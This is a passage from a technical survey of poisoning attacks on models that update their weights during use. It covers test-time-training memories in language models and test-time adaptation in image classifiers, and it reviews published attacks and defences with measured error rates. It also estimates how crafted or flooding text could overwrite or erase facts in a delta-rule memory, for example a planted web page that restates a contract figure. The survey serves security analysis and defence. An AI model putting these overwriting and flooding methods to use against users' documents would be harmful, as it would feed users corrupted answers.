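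Lufkin and colleagues also observed that the memory often nearly reset itself by forgetting almost everything, which they note makes new tokens much more likely to be surprising. An attacker might get large errors from ordinary text by placing it after such a reset. The start of a document has a similar effect. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, found that early in a sequence the memory reconstructs every token badly, so a rare fact hardly stands out. Crafted text placed there would produce large writes, but so would the harmless text around it.

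### What stands in the attacker's way

An attacker controls only the tokens, so they must search for text that produces a given key and value. The original Titans models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Someone with the weights could test every token, but there are about a billion sequences of two tokens and 33 trillion of three, so longer passages need a more efficient search. There may also be no text that produces the ideal key and value. Still, the phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues used against Mamba show that attacks on a fixed-size memory are possible with discrete text.

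Each layer has its own memory and projections, and the models Hu examined have 24 layers. A passage that contradicts what one layer has stored may be new to another and familiar to a third. The attacker doesn't have to disturb every layer, but would need to know which ones affect the answer.

An attacker without the weights can only guess whether a contradictory passage will match the stored keys, but some models' weights are public. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) lists the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series among the models that use Gated DeltaNet, and Qwen's developers have published the weights of many of their models. An attacker could also develop text on an open model and try it on a closed one, though the two models' separately trained projections may assign quite different keys to the same words.

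The write step may be the largest obstacle, because the model learns it and may have learned to discount useless surprise. An experiment in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) suggests it has. Cui gave a 46-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet model a store that keeps exact copies of 64 tokens per layer, and compared several rules for choosing those tokens. The model had to recall a number from near the start of a 4,000-token context. Without the store, it got 55% of the answer's tokens right. When the store kept the tokens with the largest errors, accuracy fell to 22%. When it kept those with the largest error times write step, which is the size of the write, accuracy rose to 67%. Many of the largest errors evidently belonged to tokens not worth keeping, and the learned write step helped to filter them out.

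The model learned this protection from natural text, and that training did not reward a small write step on text written to deceive. Cui did not test crafted text. Random characters may resemble the junk that fills parts of the web, and the model may have learned to use a small write step for them. A fluent false statement looks much more like the facts that the model learned to store. An attacker with the weights could also search for text that produces both a large error and a large write step.

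### Large writes and harmful writes

Maximizing the gradient is a poor strategy for an attacker who wants to change an answer, because the effect of a write also depends on how much it overlaps with the later query. Suppose the change in the reading is the product of the write step, the error and the overlap, and the write step is 0.5. A strange passage with an error of 2 and an overlap of 0.02 moves the reading by 0.02. A plausible sentence on the right subject might have an error of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.9, which moves the reading by 0.18, nine times as far. Clipping, which shrinks gradients above a set size, might leave the second write unchanged. Size alone was also not enough in one experiment on image classifiers that adapt at test time, where noise did no damage.

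The direction of the error matters as well. A write on the right subject does no harm if it brings the reading closer to the truth. Hu reversed the sign of every gradient in two trained models and changed nothing else. Perplexity rose from 12.8 to 2,596 in one model and from 11.3 to 1,530 in the other. Turning the updates off raised it only to 54 and 51, so writing in the wrong direction was far worse than writing nothing. An attacker can't reverse the update rule, and there may be no text that would do this much damage, but a harmful write need not be larger than a normal one.

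However, no update direction is harmful in itself. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with reversed gradients, it did slightly better than the ordinary version, with a perplexity of 16.19 against 16.43. The rest of the model had learned to use the reversed writes. They also found that extra update steps in already trained models improved the memory's fit to its keys and values but worsened the models' results, which they attribute to the mismatch with training. An attacker therefore cannot judge the damage from the memory's loss and has to measure the effect on the model's output.

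Untargeted text can still lower a model's accuracy if enough of it is written into the weights. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions about long chat histories while it wrote the text into its weights. They knew which parts held the answers, so they could vary the write strength separately for relevant and irrelevant text. Stronger writes of relevant text raised accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while stronger writes of irrelevant text lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. The method uses a dot-product loss, so surprise did not affect the writes. Irrelevant text made up most of each history, so a single odd paragraph would probably do much less damage, but an attacker who can supply many pages does not need to target them precisely.

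A model may fail to reproduce an item even when the item is stored perfectly. Swamynathan tested a 15.8-million-parameter model with a separate store that held exact copies of surprising tokens. Even when Swamynathan forced the eight digits of a passkey into that store, the model never reproduced the full passkey in 450 trials. At best, it got 17.4% of individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. A larger model might retrieve better.

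Designers cannot solve the problem by making the memory ignore surprising text, because legitimate rare facts are surprising too. Tests that hide a number in irrelevant text reward a memory for storing such facts. In a long document, an unusual figure is often the one the user will ask about, although surprise is not always a good guide to what a task needs. Laird and Clark suggest that it suited their agents badly because predicting the next image depends mostly on recent ones. If a contract sets a limit of 500 and a later amendment raises it to 900, the memory receives a similar key with a different value, just as it would from a planted false statement. A memory that resisted the false statement only because it produced a large error would also resist the amendment.

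## Poisoning image classifiers that adapt at test time

Most of the measured attacks on weights that change during use target image classifiers. A classifier trained on clear pictures does much worse on damaged ones. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that one network recognized 93.0% of ordinary pictures but only 64.8% in heavy simulated fog and 19.2% at very low contrast. Test-time adaptation recovers some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the classifier to the unlabelled pictures it receives. If one adapting model serves many people, a picture from one of them can change the results for the others.

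The experiments mostly use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and the larger ImageNet. A "C" after the name marks a version with simulated noise, blur, bad weather and similar damage.

### How the classifiers update

Yu Sun, who later led the work on test-time-training layers for language models, introduced test-time training for classifiers with other researchers in 2020. The network has a shared part followed by two branches. One branch names the object and the other estimates how far someone has turned the picture. When a new picture arrives, the system turns it by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and measures how badly the second branch guesses the angles. It knows the right answers because it did the turning, so it needs no label. It then takes a gradient step:

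W ← W − θ∇ℓₛ(W; x)

Here W stands for the weights of the shared part and the rotation branch, ℓₛ is the rotation loss, and θ is the write step. The object branch stays fixed. The online version keeps the new weights for the next picture. The rule has the same form as a memory write without momentum or a forget gate, except that θ is the same for every picture.

A method called TENT uses the entropy of the classifier's own predictions as its loss. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so each gradient step makes the model more confident, whether or not it is right. TENT changes only the scale and shift that each batch-normalization layer applies.

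Batch normalization itself subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. An ordinary classifier uses the mean and variance from training. Test-time batch normalization recomputes them from the current batch of pictures, with no loss and no gradient, and discards them afterwards. A method called DUA keeps a running average instead:

μ ← μ + ρ(μ_new − μ)

DUA computes no gradient either, but its update is arithmetically the same as a delta-rule write to a memory with a single address. The bracketed term is the error, and ρ is the step size of the write.

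| Method | What changes | Gradient write? | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Shared layers and rotation branch | Yes | Yes, in the online version |
| TENT | Scale and shift, plus batch statistics | Yes, for scale and shift | Scale and shift only |
| Test-time batch normalization | Mean and variance | No | No |
| DUA | Running mean and variance | No, but the rule has the same form | Yes |

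TENT both recomputes batch statistics and takes a gradient step, so poisoned images (ones made to harm a model that adapts to them) can affect it through either. Only the damage done through the gradient step is evidence about memory writes.

### Early attacks

Perry (2020), in *Lethean Attack*, exploited the assumption that makes test-time training work. To first order, a rotation step changes the loss on the main task, naming the object, by

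−θ ∇ℓₘ·∇ℓₛ

where ℓₘ is the main loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step helps with both tasks. Sun and the other inventors had proved this for losses that meet certain smoothness and convexity conditions. Perry looked for pictures with a negative dot product. If both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.6, a step of 0.1 raises the main loss by about 0.06.

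Perry's attack does not calculate such pictures directly, but takes pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and turns them by 90, 180 or 270 degrees before submitting them. The objects are familiar, so the main-task gradient should agree with earlier training. But the system assumes that each submitted picture is upright, so it trains the rotation branch on four wrong angles, which contradicts its earlier training on the same picture. Perry argued that the gradients should therefore conflict, but did not report measuring the conflict.

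The network started with 90.2% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. A few dozen rotated pictures disrupted it heavily, and about 1,000 reduced its accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing. Images of random pixels had no effect, so an input had to produce a harmful gradient direction as well as be unfamiliar. Noisy pictures and standard adversarial examples (pictures altered to fool a classifier) caused some forgetting, but more slowly. The model received only attack pictures between measurements, so nothing helped it recover.

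Cong and colleagues gave their attacker less information. The attacker knew which adaptation method the target used but could not see the target's weights or outputs, so the researchers trained a substitute model on similar data and used it to craft the poisoned pictures. Against test-time training, they altered each picture to raise the rotation loss at all four angles. One model that used test-time training recognized 61.9% of badly blurred CIFAR-10 pictures without adapting. Its accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 poisoned pictures and 27.0% after 100.

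The paper's best-known figure is a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after 10 poisoned images. The introduction attributes this result to test-time training, but the detailed results list it under DUA, on undamaged CIFAR-100 images. The attack added random noise to images, which disturbed the running averages, and involved no loss or gradient.

DUA's settings help explain why ten pictures were enough. Its update rate starts near 10% per picture and falls towards 0.5%, so by its published formula the first ten pictures replace about 55% of the original statistics. If the model had already processed hundreds of pictures, ten more would replace only about 5%. The attack's success therefore depends partly on the model being fresh, and it should do much less damage to an established service.

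Degrading TENT took far more poison. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned pictures, a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on foggy pictures dropped 12.5 percentage points. A variant whose loss function is less sensitive to uncertain predictions dropped 7.7 points. Cong and colleagues found test-time training easier to attack than the other methods, and they attribute this to its updating the whole feature extractor.

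Benign pictures reduced the damage. When half of a stream of 100 pictures was poisoned, accuracy under test-time training fell from 93.4% to 88.5% on undamaged pictures. Poisoned pictures also did more damage when they came last. A DUA model recognized 66.2% of blurred pictures after receiving 500 poisoned pictures and then 500 benign ones, but only 44.4% in the reverse order. Even at the lowest update rate, 500 pictures replace about 92% of the earlier statistics, so the model's statistics come mostly from the most recent pictures.

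Cong and colleagues also found that, under test-time training, benign pictures had rotation losses near zero, while poisoned ones had losses of about 1.5. Naturally damaged pictures had higher losses than clean ones too, so a defence that strictly filtered pictures by loss would reject some of those that the model most needs to adapt to.

### Attacks through shared batches

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, placed malicious pictures in the same batch as other people's. In their Distribution Invading Attack, the attacker adjusts the pixels of the malicious pictures until the model gives a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered picture. They assume that the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the benign pictures in the batch.

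With 10 malicious pictures in an ImageNet-C batch of 200, the attack worked in at least 92.8% of trials against each of six adaptation methods. A second version, meant to make every benign prediction wrong, used 20 malicious pictures and raised the error rate under test-time batch normalization from 47.8% to 79.0%.

These results provide little evidence about gradient writes. When Wu and colleagues crafted the images, they usually ignored the gradient step and attacked only the batch statistics. Targeted attacks on ImageNet-C succeeded most often against test-time batch normalization, which has no gradient step. The gradient updates in the other methods slightly reduced the success rate.

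In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the batch mean with the median, which is harder for an attacker to move. If five activations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an attacker changes the 5 to 105, the mean rises from 3 to 23 but the median stays at 3. The researchers proved that one malicious value can move a mean by any amount, while a median stays within the range of the benign values unless at least half the values are malicious. They reported better resistance than earlier defences across seven adaptation methods. However, they still calculated the variance by averaging squared distances from the median, because a fully median-based version reduced accuracy too much. One extreme activation can therefore still inflate the variance and shrink the other activations' normalized values.

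Wu and colleagues tried mixing the batch statistics with those from training, and using only the training statistics in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C, the best combination cut the attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points with little loss of accuracy. They caution that an attacker could still succeed by adding more malicious pictures.

### A test with a less powerful attacker

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, argues that these attackers had unrealistic advantages. An outsider could seldom know the current weights of a model that changes with every batch, see other users' pictures, or deliver all their poison before anyone else used the service. In the study's tests, the attacker knows the architecture and the original weights, sees the model's answers to their own pictures, and has to share the stream with benign users.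 Every picture the attacker sends to the real model counts towards their budget.

The attacker starts with a copy of the original model, called a surrogate, and after each submission trains it to match the class probabilities the real model gave. They can then craft the next pictures on the surrogate without further queries. In one attack on TENT, pictures crafted on the surrogate raised the error rate to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for pictures crafted on the real current weights and 37.3% for pictures crafted on the original ones. Against EATA, which filters out uncertain predictions and penalizes forgetting, the corresponding figures for another attack were 45.2%, 52.3% and 23.3%. Hiding the current weights therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can see the model's answers.

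The attacker also keeps the internal statistics of each poisoned picture close to those of the original. Otherwise the attack may harm only how the model handles strange pictures, not ordinary ones. In one attack on TENT, adding this constraint raised the error rate from 20.2% to 54.1%.

The study uses two objectives to craft the pictures. The high-entropy objective pushes the model's probability for the true class towards zero and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The paper justifies this by saying that uncertain predictions produce large gradients, but the gradient does not always grow with uncertainty. With two classes, the entropy gradient is zero when the model is evenly split, largest when it is about 82% confident, and small again near certainty. A model that minimizes entropy will still usually change more on an uncertain picture than on one it classifies with near-certainty.

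The low-entropy objective makes the model confident in a wrong class. Each picture produces a smaller gradient but passes filters that reject uncertain predictions, and the update then reinforces the mistake. The attacker assigns a different wrong class to each true class, which keeps the model from drifting towards a single answer and triggering safeguards against imbalance.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C when half the stream was poisoned. SAR combines filtering with a search for weights that tolerate noisy updates. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of itself, and ROID keeps mixing the original weights back in.

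| Method | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 24.56% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.54% | 18.12% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.00% | 19.06% |
| Average of seven methods | 18.28% | 36.25% | 35.61% |

Earlier attacks did much less damage when the study adapted them to these conditions. The average error rate was 20.1% with Wu and colleagues' method and 21.7% with Cong and colleagues'. The study concludes that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed".

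The comparison with a model that never adapts supports this view on CIFAR-10-C. The frozen model got 43.8% of the pictures wrong, and most of the adaptive methods did better than that even under attack. On CIFAR-100-C, the high-entropy attack raised the average error from 37.8% to 53.7%, above the frozen model's 46.2%. TENT's error rate there was 60.3% even without an attack, so adapting to unpoisoned pictures can also make a model less accurate.

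The conditions still favored the attacker in some ways. Few real attackers could supply half of a service's pictures, and the study allowed changes of up to 0.3 in pixel values that run from 0 to 1. With a tenth of the stream poisoned, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error rate from 20.7% to 39.2%. The low-entropy attack raised EATA's from 18.0% to 22.2% and SAR's from 19.0% to 19.9%.

### Which defences worked

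The same study added defences to plain entropy minimization and measured error rates on CIFAR-10-C. The confidence threshold skips the update for any picture whose prediction has an entropy above 5% of the maximum. With ten classes, a prediction has to be roughly 98% confident to pass. Augmentation trains the model to give the same answer for a picture and for altered copies of it. The moving average keeps a second set of weights, which takes only 0.1% of its value from the latest model at each update, and uses the predictions from this second set as training targets. Random restoration gives each weight a 1% chance of returning to its original value at each update.

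| Defences | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Threshold | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Threshold, augmentation and moving average | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| Random restoration only | 29.68% | 50.68% |
| All four | 20.41% | 20.30% |

The threshold halved the error rate under the high-entropy attack but helped much less against confident mistakes. Adding augmentation gave the largest further improvement, and adding the moving average as well brought error rates close to the 19.7% that TENT had without an attack. Restoration helped on its own because it returns about 63% of the weights to their original values at least once in 100 updates, but it added nothing to the other three defenses.

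Perry also found weaknesses in filters, as did Park and colleagues. In Perry's preliminary tests, a confidence threshold slowed the attack with rotated pictures but did not stop it. Park and colleagues examined batches in which 20% of the pictures were malicious. Most of the malicious pictures had low entropy, and malicious pictures made up at least 15% of those that passed the filter.

Cong and colleagues tried cleaning the pictures first by reducing the number of colours, resizing and padding them at random, and compressing them, but the poison still lowered accuracy. Training the original model on poisoned examples did protect it, but the model lost some accuracy and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long.

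Rifat et al. (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that does not require the correct labels of any test pictures. It was nearly as effective as earlier attacks that used labels, and sometimes more effective. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, it caused an error rate more than 4% higher. Rifat et al. also found existing defences "almost ineffective", so the success of augmentation and moving averages against two particular attacks may not extend to others.

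### Targeted attacks and shared updates

An operator might notice a sudden rise in one predicted label, even without knowing the correct labels. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid this kind of detection. It changes the label only for pictures that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's pictures. The attacker's pictures must be in the same batch as the victim's.

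To prepare the attack, the attacker randomly divides their own images into stand-ins for victims, malicious helpers and bystanders. They then adjust the helpers until the model mislabels the victims but labels the bystanders as usual, which conceals the attack. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimization steps. Adding them with equal weight cut the success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 37.7%, compared with 87.4% for an attack that ignored concealment. Nguyen and Nguyen reached 91.0% with a method that gave priority to mislabeling the victims. Across five adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, between 88% and 97% of images containing the trigger were given the attacker's chosen label, compared with almost none when there was no attack.

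The malicious pictures had lower entropy than benign ones, so filters did not remove them. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time when the model used medians instead of means. A moving average of the weights reduced the success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose back to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious pictures. The rehearsals use the original model without a gradient update, so the attack probably works mainly through the shared statistics, as Wu and colleagues' attack does.

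In federated systems, poison can spread without a shared batch. Each device adapts its own copy of a model to its own pictures, and a server combines the changes into a new model for everyone. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) simulated ten devices, five of them malicious, and poisoned half of each malicious device's pictures. When the devices used TENT and the server averaged their updates, accuracy on the benign devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. When the devices didn't share updates, that accuracy fell by only 0.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

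CoTTA, which was barely affected in the ICLR study, did worse than TENT here. On the benign devices, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of parameters that CoTTA updates. But accuracy under CoTTA also fell by 3.3 and 4.5 points on benign devices that shared nothing, so the spread of poison cannot explain the whole decline.

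Cutting the batch size from 200 to 10 reduced overall accuracy under attack from 78.2% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.5% to 47.0% on CIFAR-100-C. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to large batches diluting the poison, but the poisoned share was the same at every batch size. Smaller batches also made the statistics noisier and raised the number of update rounds from 75 to 1,500, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

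### What carries over to sequence memories

Perry's condition has a simple equivalent for a linear memory. Let g be the gradient of the model's final loss with respect to the memory's reading of a later query q. A write with key k and error e changes that loss by approximately

θ(k·q)(g·e)

The write does harm when this product is positive. If the error is perpendicular to g, a write of any size does no first-order damage. Something similar may explain why random pixels did not damage Perry's classifier.

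Filters should also have the same weakness in surprise-driven memory. A filter on surprise would catch text that produces large errors, much as an entropy threshold catches uncertain images. But it would miss text that produces a series of small errors in the same harmful direction, which resembles the low-entropy attack.

The attacks through batch statistics mostly don't carry over to language models, because these usually normalize each token's representation separately and users don't normally share a memory. Much of the evidence from Wu and colleagues and from Nguyen and Nguyen therefore doesn't apply, nor does the ten-picture result against DUA. The federated experiments would apply if a provider combined memory updates from many users or let one memory persist across their conversations.

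Attackers also have more control over a classifier's inputs, because they can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. Rotated images didn't need that precision, so simple attacks that contradict familiar material may still work. The surrogate method would be harder to copy, because someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't see any of the model's answers.

The largest difference between a classifier and a sequence memory of the Titans type is what the updated weights contain. A classifier's updates change the weights that hold its trained skill, which is why Perry could reduce a good model to chance accuracy. A Titans-type memory mainly holds the current context, so resetting it removes the damage without affecting the model's general knowledge of language.

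The models built by Tandon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues fall between the two cases because they write into a language model's ordinary layers. A harmful write could damage trained skills until the weights return to their starting values, so the classifier results apply more closely to these models than to a separate memory that starts empty.

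## Overwriting and filling a fixed-size memory

An attacker who wants a key-value memory to lose a fact can overwrite what is stored at that fact's address or fill the memory with other material. How much text each attack needs depends on how many pairs the memory can hold and how much their keys overlap.

### How many pairs a matrix can return

A matrix memory returns a set of pairs exactly if Mkᵢ = vᵢ for every one of them. If keys have d components, at most d of them can be linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. Any further key is such a sum, so its reading follows from the others. For example, if k₃ = 0.6k₁ + 0.8k₂, then

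Mk₃ = 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂

whatever value the text gives for k₃. The memory can return a different value for k₃ only if it returns something wrong for k₁ or k₂. For d linearly independent keys, some matrix always returns every value exactly.

The delta rule may not find that matrix in one pass through the text. Suppose two keys overlap by 0.6, and the model stores 1 at the first key and then 0 at the second, with β = 1. The second write lowers the reading at the first key from 1 to 0.64, even though a two-dimensional memory can hold both pairs. An attacker can therefore damage content long before the memory is full. Unstable update settings can reduce the number of usable dimensions further.

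In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues give the limit as O(d), meaning at most a constant multiple of d, and analyse two ways to raise it. They prove that a memory with two or more layers can hold at least O(d·dᵥ) pairs, where dᵥ is the length of a value. Their upper bound also grows with the widths of the hidden layers. With 64-component keys and values, and ignoring constants, the lower bound is 4,096 pairs, compared with 64 under the O(d) limit. A narrow network cannot store that many arbitrary values, because 4,096 values of 64 components contain 262,144 numbers, while a two-layer memory with 256 hidden units has only 32,768 weights. A real memory also takes only one gradient step per token or chunk, so it may hold much less than its weights allow.

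Their other method keeps the matrix but lengthens the keys by adding products of their components. With products of up to p components, the limit rises to O(dᵖ). For d = 64 and p = 2, the longer key has 2,145 entries, so the matrix can hold about 2,100 pairs, but it is more than 33 times as large. Products also make weakly related keys more distinct. If the memory used only the second-order products, an overlap of 0.3 would shrink to 0.09, but an overlap of 0.95 only to 0.90. This would hinder an attacker who writes at random addresses much more than one who can nearly reproduce the victim's key. ATLAS also keeps the constant and first-order terms, with learned weights, so its actual overlaps depend on training. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) studies the same kind of interference in additive memories whose keys pass through random features.

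Many questions only require the model to pick the right answer from a set of candidates, not recall it exactly. By that standard, a matrix can hold more than d facts. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reports that the maximum number of facts, p, follows d² ~ p log p. Ignoring constants, this gives roughly 630 facts for d = 64. This result is for the best possible matrix, but a memory that updates itself while reading will usually have a worse one.

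### Blurring and replacing

Under additive writing, the reading at a stored key kⱼ is

Mkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ(kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

where the sum covers all the other pairs. Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, call the unwanted sum a memory collision. The correct value stays at full strength however many pairs follow, but the interference grows. If the keys and values are random vectors of length one, n other pairs produce interference with a typical length of √(n/d). With d = 64, sixty-four other pairs therefore produce interference as long as the value itself.

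A delta-rule write removes some of the old value as it adds the new one. Suppose the memory holds only the victim's value v₀, and the attacker writes v at a key whose overlap with the victim's is c. The victim's reading becomes

(1 − βc²)v₀ + βcv

With β = 1 and an overlap of 0.9, the reading contains 19% of the old value and 90% of the new. At an overlap of 0.5, it contains 75% of the old value and 50% of the new. The new value has more weight than the old when the overlap exceeds about 0.62.

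*Memory by Design* (2026) compares the change a write causes at another key with the change it causes at its own, and finds the same ratio under the delta rule and additive writing, so the delta rule doesn't spread its changes more widely. For keys of length one, the ratio is the overlap between the two keys. Unlike additive writing, the delta rule can reverse what an earlier write stored, which helps both someone correcting a fact and someone falsifying it.

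The correction seems to become more useful as a memory fills up. When Hu left the memory's prediction out of the error, performance dropped only slightly or even improved near the start of each 2,048-token passage, and the drop was generally larger later on. Hu cautions that the test did not isolate conflicting facts, so something other than stale content could explain the pattern.

### How many writes it takes to lose a fact

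In a matrix memory with d = 64, β = 1 and no forget gate, a write with key k first multiplies the memory on the right by I − kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and then adds vkᵀ. The multiplication removes what the memory held along k and leaves directions perpendicular to k unchanged. The victim's reading at k₀ keeps the fraction 1 − (k·k₀)² of its value.

A write at the victim's own key has an overlap of 1 and erases the old value completely. An attacker who writes at 64 keys, all at right angles to one another, covers every direction in the space and replaces everything the memory held. Thirty-two such writes remove half of a stored value on average.

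Random keys are less efficient because they partly repeat one another. The squared components of a vector of length one add up to 1, so the squared overlap between a random key and the victim's key averages 1/d. Each write therefore leaves an average fraction of 1 − 1/d. The keys are independent, so the averages multiply, and after n writes the expected surviving fraction is

(1 − 1/d)ⁿ

For d = 64, this is 36.5% after 64 writes and 1.8% after 256.

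The table compares this with an additive memory that receives the same random writes. Interference here means the typical length of the vector that the new writes add to the victim's reading, when every value has length one.

| Random writes | Additive: old value left | Additive: interference | Delta rule: old value left | Delta rule: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0.50 | 77.7% | 0.47 |
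| 64 | 100% | 1.00 | 36.5% | 0.80 |
| 256 | 100% | 2.00 | 1.8% | 0.99 |

The additive memory is harder to flood than the delta-rule memory. After 256 writes, the old value in the additive memory still has half the length of the interference, while the delta-rule memory retains almost none of the old value. The delta rule was designed to keep a memory current when keys recur, and its advantage disappears when an attacker supplies a stream of new keys.

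A smaller write step slows the loss, because the surviving fraction becomes (1 − β/d)ⁿ. With β = 0.5, about 61% of the old value survives 64 random writes and 13% survives 256. With β = 0.042, the highest typical step in Hu's measurements, about 85% would survive 256 writes, though this estimate is rough because of layer normalization.

Each write removes an old value and adds a new one, and these calculations cover only the removal. Irie and Gershman point out that a write changes nothing if the memory already predicts its value, because it puts back exactly what it removes. To have any effect, a flood must therefore include values that the memory predicts incorrectly.

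Ordinary text would also flood the memory if every token wrote at a random key with β = 1, and few facts would last for a page. Trained models avoid this by choosing keys and write steps according to content, as *Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026) showed with a small variant of DeltaNet. The model learned 32 new key-value pairs in each sequence, then picked the right value from among that sequence's values 99.95% of the time. Recall stayed almost perfect when filler containing no new pairs extended the text before the question to 1,798 tokens.

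A flooding attacker therefore needs text that produces larger write steps or more varied keys than harmless filler does. Larson's results do not show how many pairs would overload the model. A model tested with 48 pairs stayed near chance, but it had received only a quarter of the main training budget.

### Targeting a fact and flooding the memory

An attacker who cannot reproduce the victim's key exactly may still get close by writing several variations on the same subject. Suppose each variation has overlap c with the victim's key and otherwise points in a random direction. With β = 1, on average a fraction (1 − c²)ⁿ survives n writes. Flooding with random keys is the special case in which c² averages 1/d.

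| Overlap with the victim's key | Left after one write | Writes needed to leave less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 32 |
| Random key, d = 64 | 98.4% | 191 |

Even a moderately good guess saves the attacker most of the work. A targeted write can also replace the old value with one the attacker chooses, whereas flooding only makes retrieval unreliable. Targeting leaves most of the memory intact, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

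An attacker needs to know less to flood the memory than to overwrite a specific target. Models usually divide the memory in each layer into several matrices, called heads, which compute different keys for the same token. A targeted passage has to produce a key close to the victim's in every head that matters to the answer. A flood writes to all the heads at once, so it needs no more text for 30 heads than for one. With β = 1, the flood would need 191 writes, which take less than a page of text. With β = 0.05, it would need about 3,800, which an attacker who controls a long document could still supply.

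An attacker could combine filling and overwriting by first flooding the memory and then stating the replacement fact. Flooding the memory afterward would weaken the replacement fact too.

### Reusing names and phrasing

An outsider who has never seen the user's document may still know what kind it is. Supplier contracts, for instance, often use standard headings and similar wording for liability limits and delivery dates. A web page that uses the same names and phrases may therefore produce similar keys.

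*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that overwriting works. Its model replaces the usual matrix with a large table of slots. For each token, the model scores the slots, selects 64 in each head, and writes only to those, using a gated delta rule. In one test, the text changed a fact about the same entity several times. Successive writes landed on the same slots 130 to 350 times more often than chance, and the model gave the newest value in 47 of 48 trials. An outsider who states a new value for an entity the user has already mentioned would be doing much the same thing.

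This test was benign, as were all of Cabannes and colleagues' measurements. Nobody searched for wording that would hit a particular slot, and the text that changed each fact presumably named the entity clearly. An outsider who has to guess the name or the phrasing would probably do worse. In Hu's simulation with noisy keys, replacement became much weaker as the keys diverged, which suggests that the advantage could fade quickly.

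*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar effect when ordinary training adds new facts to a model's permanent weights. In its account, the new answer sets the size of the disturbance, and the overlap between keys determines which old facts it reaches. When the new facts were about UUIDs, long identifiers with no meaning, the model forgot 0 to 4 percentage points of what it had known, even after a million new facts. Forgetting rose sharply when the new subjects resembled real names.

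The researchers measured the overlap before training, and it correctly ranked four kinds of key by how much forgetting each would cause. An attacker with a copy of the weights could rank candidate phrasings the same way before publishing any of them. But the amounts of forgetting don't carry over to a fast memory, because ordinary training repeats its examples and uses much smaller steps.

### Collisions in a much larger memory

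The table in Sparse Delta Memory lets designers enlarge the memory without increasing the arithmetic per token. An 8-billion-parameter version holds about 8 billion numbers in its memory, compared with 2.2 million in a Gated DeltaNet of the same size. Both models combine a fixed-size memory with attention over the latest 128 tokens. Cabannes and colleagues tested them on RULER, a set of tasks that hide facts in long texts, and compared them with a model whose long-range layers use full attention.

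The hardest tasks for a fixed-size memory contain many similar pairs. The table gives the percentage of exact answers, averaged over texts of about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens.

| Task | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse Delta Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve one of several pairs | 75.3 | 32.9 | 59.3 |
| Retrieve one pair from a text made up only of similar pairs | 58.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Retrieve one pair whose key and value are UUIDs | 29.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

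The second task resembles a flooding attack that uses the same format as the victim's data. A text of 8,000 tokens contains roughly 350 lines, each pairing a different two-word name with a seven-digit number. Increasing the memory several thousandfold raised accuracy only from 1.0% to 4.7%.

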